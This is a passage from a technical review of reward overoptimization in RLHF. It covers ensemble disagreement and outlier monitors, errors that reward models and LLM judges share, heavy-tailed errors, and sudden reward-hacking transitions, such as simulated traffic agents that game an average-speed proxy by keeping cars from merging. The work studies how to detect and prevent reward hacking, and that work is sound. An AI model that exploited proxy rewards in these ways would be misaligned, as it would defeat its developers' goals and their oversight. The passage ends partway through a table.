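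More recent methods also focus on prevention. *Judging the Judges* (2026) studies training in which two language models grade each answer against a rubric. It measures their disagreement as the difference between their ratings divided by the largest possible difference, so ratings of 2 and 5 on a five-point scale give 0.75. If this exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average for the undisputed answers to the same prompt. The training algorithm updates the policy based on how far each answer's reward is from the group's average, so the disputed answer no longer affects the policy. The threshold filters individual answers but doesn't test whether the run is going wrong. A developer could log the share of disputed answers as a possible alarm, but would still need to find out what share is normal.

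*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared ensembles of four reward models with a single model made by merging several specialized components. In most versions, the merged model led to higher gold rewards under PPO than the average, worst-case or variance-penalized ensembles, and it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. But it gives only one score per answer, so a developer who adopts it for efficiency has no disagreement to monitor.

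### What an alarm would need

None of these ensemble studies reports a tested alarm threshold for a training run, a lead time or a false-alarm rate. The closest result is the point, at 150,000 samples, where Bai and colleagues found that two reward models diverged. They read this figure off the curves after training, and there are no human measurements from the same runs to show when quality peaked.

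Setting a threshold is easy if the policy doesn't change. Bukharin and colleagues count an answer's disagreement as unusually high if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the initial policy. If disagreement is normally distributed, about 2.5% of the initial policy's answers exceed this level. A batch of 1,000 answers would contain about 25 of these, give or take five, so 50 would be clear evidence of a change.

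But training is supposed to change the policy, and a policy that has learned to write better answers than those in the preference data may also cause more disagreement, because the reward models weren't trained on answers like these. The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore the one among optimized policies that are still improving.

How useful an alarm is also depends on how common failures are. Suppose it goes off in 90% of failing runs and 10% of healthy ones. Then 69% of alarms are correct if one run in five fails, but only 32% are correct if one in twenty fails.

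Wang and colleagues show how researchers could determine the onset before testing an alarm. They require both the gap between proxy and gold reward and the share of high-scoring answers that use the known shortcut to be large enough. They chose their thresholds in advance and used the onset that those thresholds produced most often. Five authors then checked the surrounding answers without knowing which period they came from. Researchers could apply the same procedure to runs with an ensemble to see whether disagreement rises before the onset.

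Other signals have come closer to a tested alarm. Beigi and colleagues report that questioning the policy gave about 40 training steps of warning, though they call their threshold descriptive. *EvalStop* reports false-alarm rates, but its detector relies on outside evaluations of real performance. Its results also show that an alarm has to run often. Evaluating after every 5% of planned training saved 24% of the computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

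### Warning signs from a single reward model

A developer can also look for overoptimization with a single reward model. The simplest check is whether it gives the policy's answers unusually high scores. Bai and colleagues found that one policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still within the usual range. They concluded that training had overoptimized harmlessness. This was consistent with their earlier policies, which gave exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. However, a high score alone is a poor warning sign, because scores rise in every successful training run.

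A more informative check uses the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an answer before scoring it. *InfoRM* (2024) trains this representation to keep the information that predicts preferences and discard the rest. Answers that GPT-4 judged overoptimized usually lay far from the initial policy's answers in this representation.

The paper measures this with a cluster separation index. It groups the current policy's answers into clusters, finds the centre of each cluster, and measures the distance d_i from that centre to the nearest answer from the initial policy. With |C_i| answers in cluster i, the index is

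CSI = Σ |C_i| · d_i

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 10. If ten of them later move to a separate cluster at a distance of 20 and the other 90 stay, the index rises to 209.

In a run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. InfoRM supplied the representation but wasn't used to train the policy, so a developer can use InfoRM purely as a monitor. The method doesn't work reliably with a standard reward model's own representation, where unusual answers are often not overoptimized.

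Unlike the ensemble studies, *InfoRM* also gives an explicit stopping rule. Training stops when the index changes by more than ten times its average change over all previous evaluations. The factor of ten was chosen empirically, and the paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate for it. The rule also detects sudden failures better than gradual ones. If the index rises by the same amount at every evaluation, the rule never stops the run. Even if each change is twice as large as the last, the rule doesn't stop the run until the eleventh evaluation, when the change is about a thousand times the first one.

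The jump at steps 600 to 700 also doesn't establish a lead time, because it coincided with the appearance of the unusual answers. The run used human preference data, so there was no gold model to measure when quality peaked. The paper repeats the comparison on sixteen datasets, but these supplied prompts for generating answers, so they aren't sixteen independent training runs. The paper acknowledges that the monitoring has some latency.

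Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a later version of this work, replace the index with the proportion of unusual answers. They take the average μ and covariance matrix Σ of the initial policy's representations and calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new answer's representation s:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance D gives more weight to deviations in directions where the initial policy's answers vary little. If the initial representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The researchers flag answers for which this probability is below 1%.

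The flagged share has a clearer baseline than the cluster separation index, since an unchanged policy should have about 1% of its answers flagged. In runs with four language models, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for standard reward models. But Miao and colleagues again found that it rose when outliers appeared. The share therefore detects hacking already under way, and it would give early warning only if an alarm could respond to the first few outliers before they lower the policy's average quality.

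The evidence that outliers are hacks also depends on GPT-4, which checked for familiar problems such as excessive caution and repetitive text. A new kind of hack might not produce outliers, and if it did, GPT-4 might not detect it.

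## Errors that all the reward models share

Because shared errors produce no disagreement, low disagreement doesn't show that a proxy is safe.

### Flaws that survived ensembling

Eisenstein and colleagues studied policies trained against the average score of five separately pretrained reward models, and found the effects of several errors that the reward models shared. They compared the policies' answers with the preference data and looked for features that training had changed greatly.

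On the assistant task, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Policies trained individually against three of the five reward models showed the same rise, so most of the reward models in the ensemble, but perhaps not all, had this flaw.

On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did a measure of how much they copied from the original post. The preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more, but training amplified these differences. The summaries grew much longer under every member of the ensemble.

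The third task rewarded news summaries for being consistent with their source. The summaries became shorter and lost most of their specific detail, measured by how many numbers they contained. All five reward models rewarded this change, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and ensembles improved little on single reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that such a narrow goal let every policy find the same simple strategy.

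One proposed explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. If the preferred summaries in the training data are slightly longer, each reward model can learn that longer is better and apply this to lengths it has never seen. The models then all make the same error.

Disagreement between the reward models grew during training on the Reddit task, so it might have triggered a warning. But the warning would not have shown that the summaries' length was a problem, because the reward models were ranking summaries from the same policy. Once all of these summaries are too long, a shared bias toward length has little effect on their ranking.

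### Splitting error into shared and individual parts

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab calculate how shared errors affect an ensemble's average score and its disagreement. They put all the reward models on a common scale, so that each score is the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset shared by all answers to the prompt, and an error that varies from answer to answer. Of the offset and the error, only the error can change which answer wins.

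Suppose there are J reward models, each error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. If r isn't negative, each error can be split into a shared part with variance r·s² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging the scores leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the individual part by J, which gives

error variance of the average = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

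Disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared part moves every score by the same amount and so cancels out. If the offsets are also equal, this leaves

expected disagreement = s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J

The two quantities add up to s². For errors of a given size, if disagreement falls, the error variance of the average rises by the same amount. The table shows this for five reward models with s² = 1.

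| Correlation r | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The ensemble whose reward models disagree least has the least reliable average. The last column gives the number of reward models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate, J/(1 + (J − 1)r). At r = 0.6, adding more reward models hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, models with independent errors.

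A developer usually doesn't know s² or r, and so can't infer the error variance of the average from disagreement alone. Disagreement of 0.32 could come from the reward models in the third row of the table, whose average has an error variance of 0.68. It could also come from five reward models with independent errors of variance 0.4, whose average has an error variance of 0.08.

Disagreement between the reward models is a better guide if r, the correlation between their errors, stays constant while the errors grow. If r stays at 0.6 and s², the error variance of each model, doubles, then disagreement and the error variance of the average both double, so an alarm based on disagreement would work as intended. But r may not stay constant during training, and if the growing errors are mostly shared, disagreement hardly changes.

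### How far selection can exploit the average

Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. Afrin and Shihab limit how much this can inflate the score. If v is the error variance of the average and a developer picks the best of K answers, the score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

√(2·v·log K)

on average, apart from the offset. The proof uses the same steps as the earlier ceilings on the gain in gold reward.

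For K = 1,000, the limit is 1.66 at r = 0 and 3.07 at r = 0.6. On average, the chosen answer is worse than the best of the 1,000 by at most twice these amounts.

The actual overstatement is usually smaller, because answers also score highly by being good. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the errors are normal and independent of it. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is then overstated by about 0.59 at r = 0 and 1.70 at r = 0.6, and its true quality is 2.96 and 2.50 respectively. Shared error makes selection less effective here, but quality keeps rising with K in both cases. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the overstatement at a given K, but it does not predict a peak in quality.

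The limit also requires that extreme errors be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance doesn't establish this. When a search adapts to earlier scores, the condition has to hold at every step, given everything the search has already found. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can violate the condition by moving the policy towards answers on which the reward models are no longer calibrated. The limit therefore suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning.

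### Why scores alone can't reveal shared error

A better statistic than disagreement would not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the reward models' scores can identify shared error without further assumptions. The proof is short:

1. Each reward model's score for an answer is the true quality q, plus an offset, plus its error e.
2. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers to a prompt.
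3. Imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and every reward model's error is e − h.
4. The h cancels, so every score is the same in both worlds.
5. Disagreement, correlations between scores and any other statistic computed from the scores are therefore also the same, although the shared error differs by h.

For example, suppose three reward models score a long answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and a short answer 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1. These scores fit two cases equally well. The long answer may have a quality of 2 and the short one a quality of 0, in which case no error is larger than 0.1. Or the long answer may have a quality of 0 and the short one a quality of 2, in which case all three models overrate the long answer by about 2 and underrate the short one by about 2.

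An alarm based on the trend in scores over a whole training run is ambiguous for the same reason as one based on a single batch.

A developer can overcome this limit by adding assumptions about how errors arise. CARE, a method Afrin and Shihab mention, models the judges' scores as a mixture of hidden quality and shared confounders such as length. It can recover quality without gold labels if its model of the errors is correct, but the scores alone can't show whether that model is correct.

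### Measuring the effective number of judges

Afrin and Shihab measured shared error by using a held-out reward model as the standard of quality. They combined four reward models from three model families into an ensemble and tested it on answers from two small language models. The four reward models amounted to 1.56 effective judges on one language model's answers and 1.49 on the other's.

These figures may exaggerate how much error the reward models share, because the held-out model makes errors too. Subtracting its score from each reward model's score adds the same noise to every measured error, and this noise can't be distinguished from shared error. Suppose four reward models have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the held-out model has independent noise with the same variance. Each measured error then has a variance of 2, half of which is common to all four. The measured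 correlation is 0.5, and the effective number is 1.6 instead of 4. The audit's results could therefore come from heavily shared errors, noise in the held-out model, or a mix of both.

The held-out model can also bias the result in the other direction. If it overrates long answers as much as the ensemble does, subtracting its score removes that flaw from the measured errors, and the ensemble looks more independent than it is.

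A second audit avoided both problems by using school mathematics problems and judging each attempt by whether its final answer was correct. It tested every combination of five reward models on 120 problems, with up to 32 attempts at each. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the score overstated quality.

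The researchers then compared the plain average with five other ways of using the scores, including taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and using weights based on the measured correlations. None clearly beat the average, but the test could have detected only large differences. Just 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, and about 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct attempt. The plain average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the six rules ranged from 9 to 13.

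### Shared errors across model families

Studies of language models answering questions suggest that building the ensemble from different companies' models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

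Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar errors. They studied 130 models, compared each only with models from other developers, and adjusted for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. If the trend continues, ensembles of stronger models may share more of their errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number directly for nine language models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones on this task, and 1.99 on a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two answers. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the figure on the main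 task to 1.93. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different families.

Agreement among these nine judges was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would have been. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous, so the annotators' majority label may not be the only reasonable one. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.67 independent judges. Disagreement was still informative, since the panel's majority label was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and only 63.1% of the others.

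Even an accurate measurement of correlation can understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine this risk. Suppose two models are each wrong half the time, independently of each other. If a third model is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right, the three are never all wrong together. If it is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. The correlation between any two models is zero in both cases.

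Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models from mid-2026, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas standard statistical models predicted 2.1% to 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Voting can't correct an error that most of the voters make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a developer without the answers would not have known which one to trust. High confidence doesn't show that a shared answer is right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions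 with high confidence, though the comparison covered only 46 questions.

Some published correlations probably overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical between human forecasters. A correlation of 0.77 would make the three models worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters who reason independently will have correlated errors.

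Most of this evidence concerns models that answer questions, not reward models. Direct tests of reward models also find that they share some flaws but not others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, four of them among the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an expression of doubt. All five also tended to favour agreement with the user. On questions they otherwise judged correctly, they endorsed a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

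The five reward models had different biases about length. The oldest favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier flaw. A policy that padded its answers would therefore cause disagreement between the oldest model and these newer ones, but a policy that sounded unduly confident might not.

Shared preference data is one likely source of these flaws. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models built on two families of language model but trained on the same comparisons. When only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Yet on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The models had developed a strong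 preference for jargon from a slight imbalance in the data, as happened with the length of Reddit summaries.

A shared preference isn't always an error. The same reward models strongly favoured list-formatted answers, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those test pairs, because people often preferred the lists too. Human judgements were needed to show that the preference for jargon was a flaw and that the preference for lists mostly was not.

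The choice of base model also matters. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available language models, start with different preferences among value-laden words. These differences shrink as the reward models learn from preference data. Mixing base models therefore adds some variety, but training them all on the same comparisons removes part of it. A developer who wants independent errors needs to vary both the base models and the comparisons.

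### Checking the ensemble against an outside anchor

The identification limit applies only to the ensemble's scores. A developer can avoid it by using an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human judgement, a held-out reward model or a program that checks answers for correctness.

An exact checker is the best anchor because it makes no errors that the reward models could share. But it has to check what the developer wants. An incomplete set of tests for a program is a proxy, and a policy can learn to exploit its gaps. Where a complete checker exists, the developer can measure quality directly during training and has less need for a warning from disagreement between reward models.

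For other tasks, Afrin and Shihab propose using two imperfect anchors. Let e be the error of the ensemble's average score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two anchors. Measuring the ensemble against each anchor gives e − η₁ and e − η₂, whose product is

e² − e·η₁ − e·η₂ + η₁·η₂

If the last three terms average zero, the average of the product equals the variance of e, with no contribution from the anchors' noise. This requires each anchor's errors to average zero and be uncorrelated with the ensemble's errors, and the two anchors' errors to be uncorrelated with each other. In a simulation that met these conditions, with a true variance of 0.625 and anchor noise of variance 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two anchors gave 0.623.

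Two reward models from different families may not meet these conditions. Afrin and Shihab compared one built on Llama with one built on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was not a good measure of quality there. Goel and colleagues identify a related problem with using a language model as the anchor. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

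The anchor is more useful if it was not trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with two larger models, one trained on the ensemble's preference data and one not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking with the second.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to use anchor measurements to certify a limit on how far the ensemble's choice could fall short of the best available answer. They used the mathematics problems, with the exact checker as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The guarantee was valid but uninformative, because in all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and number of attempts, the limit was no lower than the largest shortfall possible on the scale. The estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. Reducing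 that allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

A developer who gives up the guarantee can estimate the average overstatement with far fewer checks. If the ensemble's errors have a standard deviation of 1, comparing its scores with an exact checker's on 400 of the policy's current answers gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. Using an anchor with independent noise of the same size raises the standard error to only 0.07. But if the anchor shares the ensemble's flaw, the estimate will be too low however many answers the developer checks.

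## Heavy-tailed errors and sudden drops in true reward

Fitted curves and disagreement alarms can give early warning only if early measurements contain some sign of the later failure. There may be no such sign if a reward model's rare errors are very large, or if a policy finds a new way to earn reward partway through training. How much this matters depends on why true reward falls.

### Independent noise doesn't cause a fall

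In the earlier example of a proxy with independent normal noise, true reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. If X is the true reward and Z is the noise, Gao and colleagues show that answers with a proxy reward of s have an average true reward of

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X and Z both average zero and have variances of 1 and 4, the fraction is one fifth. Answers that score 5 then have an average true reward of 1, and those that score 10 have an average of 2. Under best-of-n, true reward would reach 1.45 at n = 1,000 and 1.91 at n = 60,000, compared with 3.24 and 4.27 for a perfect proxy. The noise removes more than half of the gain, but true reward still rises as n increases.

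Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, which occurs on answers unlike the reward model's training data. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to *d*, so they interpret the gap between its slope and the coefficient *a* in their formulas as the loss caused by noise. They attribute the coefficient *b* mostly to extremal failure, and they attribute its smooth decline as reward models get larger to greater robustness.

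An experiment by Gui and colleagues shows how much an unfamiliar input can matter. One reward model scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several formats. When the model was given the question and answer as usual, accuracy peaked at n = 64 with no clear fall afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. There was no clear fall when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question alone can't explain the drop.

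Under reinforcement learning, the coefficients don't neatly separate the two kinds of loss, because the split depends on the unit of KL. Switching from nats to bits multiplies every distance by 1.2, and because the formula contains log d, part of b moves into a. For example, if the proxy's slope is 1.2, a = 1 and b = 0.4 in nats, the loss to noise is 17% of the slope. After converting to bits, it is 11%.

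Noise can also reverse the gain if its size depends on the quality of the answer. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst answers, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. The highest scores then come mostly from bad answers with large positive errors. In one of their simulations, true reward fell by 1.9 standard deviations from its peak. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, since one of the failing proxies still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

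### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome also depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if, for every positive number k,

e^(k·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

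If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn as much proxy reward as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, take the answers that score above a high threshold T and raise their combined probability from p to q, leaving everything else in proportion. For small q, the KL divergence is about

q·log(q/p) − q

If T increases and q = 10/T, the boosted answers become rarer but each gets a higher proxy reward, so boosting still raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10 at each value of T. The table compares a heavy tail, where p = 1/T³, with an exponential tail, where p = e^(−T).

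| Threshold T | Share of answers above T after the change | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row while the KL shrinks towards zero. With the exponential tail, it rises by 10 and the KL stays near 10 nats.

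The true reward hardly changes in the last row. If it is normally distributed, it can rise by at most σ·√(2·KL), which is less than 0.03 standard deviations in that row. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality.

Light-tailed errors avoid the problem if they are independent of quality. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's initial probability by e^(proxy/β). Since the proxy is true reward plus error, this factor equals e^(true/β) · e^(error/β). Because the error is independent of quality, e^(error/β) is the same on average for good and bad answers. The policy therefore achieves the same true reward as it would with a perfect proxy and the same β, although its KL divergence from the initial policy is higher. True reward then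 keeps rising as the developer weakens the penalty. This result holds only if the average of e^(error/β) is finite, which is always true for normal errors but never for heavy-tailed ones. With an exponential tail, the average is finite only if the penalty is strong enough.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast when a developer accepts only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and the true reward has a much lighter tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also concludes that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimization is merely useless or harmful.

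Even so, a developer who knew the tail was heavy wouldn't know when the decline would start. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distribution, which has a heavy tail that gets thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, true reward peaked and fell before n = 512. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512. In theory, it must eventually return to its starting value, at a rate proportional to n^(−1/v) for v degrees of freedom. For n^(−1/v) to get as small with 30 degrees of freedom as it is with 2.5 at n = 512, about 3 × 10³² draws would be needed.

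### Why a small KL divergence may be false reassurance

A warning plotted against KL works only if serious exploitation requires a noticeable change in the policy, and under heavy-tailed errors it may not. In the last row of the table, one answer in 100,000 accounts for almost all the extra proxy reward. A developer who inspected 1,000 answers would have about a 1% chance of seeing such an answer.

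Training may never find such a policy. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers the policy produces, and in the table's second row the extreme answers start with a combined probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both proxy reward and KL keep growing.

They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. The policy has to divide a limited KL budget among writing better ordinary answers, hacking more often and making each hack more extreme. Once hacks supply most of the reward, the policy may gain more by giving up quality in ordinary answers than by hacking less often. True reward could then end up near its starting value while KL stays on target.

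One remedy is a different measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. Its version of order 2 is

D₂ = log of the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of (new probability / initial probability)

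KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, whereas D₂ averages the ratio and then takes the logarithm. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, D₂ rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4 nats as the KL falls. D₂ also limits the proxy reward whenever the initial scores have a finite variance, because the optimized policy's average score can't exceed √(e^D₂ · average squared initial score). In experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on a reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that penalizing Rényi divergence kept proxy and gold reward closer together than penalizing KL did.

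Developers can also cap the reward. This prevents the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a new error if the true reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward excluded them. Compressing high scores doesn't help under best-of-n if it preserves their order, because the same answer is still selected.

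### Do reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail.

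They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24 on the Starling reward model, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would need more than 13 nats of KL divergence to raise its average score by about 0.02. Heavy tails would allow a much larger gain with much less divergence.

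These tests suggest light tails but can't establish them. A sample of 16,000 contains little information about errors rarer than one in 16,000, but Gao and colleagues selected from up to 60,000 answers. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the scores, which could differ from the tail of the errors.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses scores from a toxicity classifier to show that estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model seemed to make the tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30. The classifier's scale, which stops at 1, also made the tails for all four language models look heavy. On a scale without limits, they were light. Zhou estimates that detecting even a moderate difference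 in tail shape takes about 31,000 prompts per model.

If reward models do have light tails, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is wrong because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

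Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the proxy fails even though its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. True reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to answers with a true reward between −1 and 1. Answers that score above 1 then have an average true reward of about 0.74. Above 3, the average is only 0.34, because most of the answers are middling ones with large positive errors. At extreme scores the average rises slowly back towards 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to score that high. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to zero. In either case, true reward never rises far, whereas a perfect proxy would increase it without limit.

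*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) concludes that dependence between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. The example above shows that this can't hold for every form of dependence if a fall in true reward counts as a change.

Real reward models show a similar kind of dependence. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* compared six of them on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, incorrect answers eventually win, and the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

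n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. Suppose the means are one point apart and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the crossover is at about 270,000 draws. If it is 1.3, the crossover is at about 260. A small error in measuring the spread of scores can therefore make the forecast wrong by a factor of a thousand.

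### Sudden drops as models grow

In these models of noise, true reward usually changes gradually. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where it dropped abruptly. They trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID response, blood-sugar control in diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related one, and some measured a goal in only part of the environment. For each proxy, they trained agents of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

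True reward fell as agents grew under five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation, it dropped sharply as the agents' behaviour changed. The researchers call these drops phase transitions. In the fifth case, blood-sugar control, true reward declined without a phase transition.

In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway from a side road, and the agent controlled some of them. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. For example, using invented numbers, 19 cars at 30 metres per second and one stopped car average 28.5, which is higher than if all 20 slowed to 27. The proxy reward therefore rose, while the average journey became much longer because some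 cars never completed theirs.

The smaller agents didn't use this strategy at all, so measuring them gave little warning. The correlation between proxy and true reward was also an unreliable warning sign. It was positive in most of the environments, including some where true reward fell, and negative only in this merging task. Pan and colleagues conclude that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems."

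### Detecting the changed behaviour

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify a bad agent without seeing its true reward. In each situation the agent being tested encountered, the detector compared its probability of taking each action with that of a trusted agent, usually a small one with acceptable performance. It combined the differences into one suspicion score. The three detectors in the table differ in how they measure and combine these differences. The percentages show how often a detector gave a bad agent a higher score than an acceptable one, so 50% is chance.

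| Task and type of flaw | Agents (bad ones) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, measured in only one area | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
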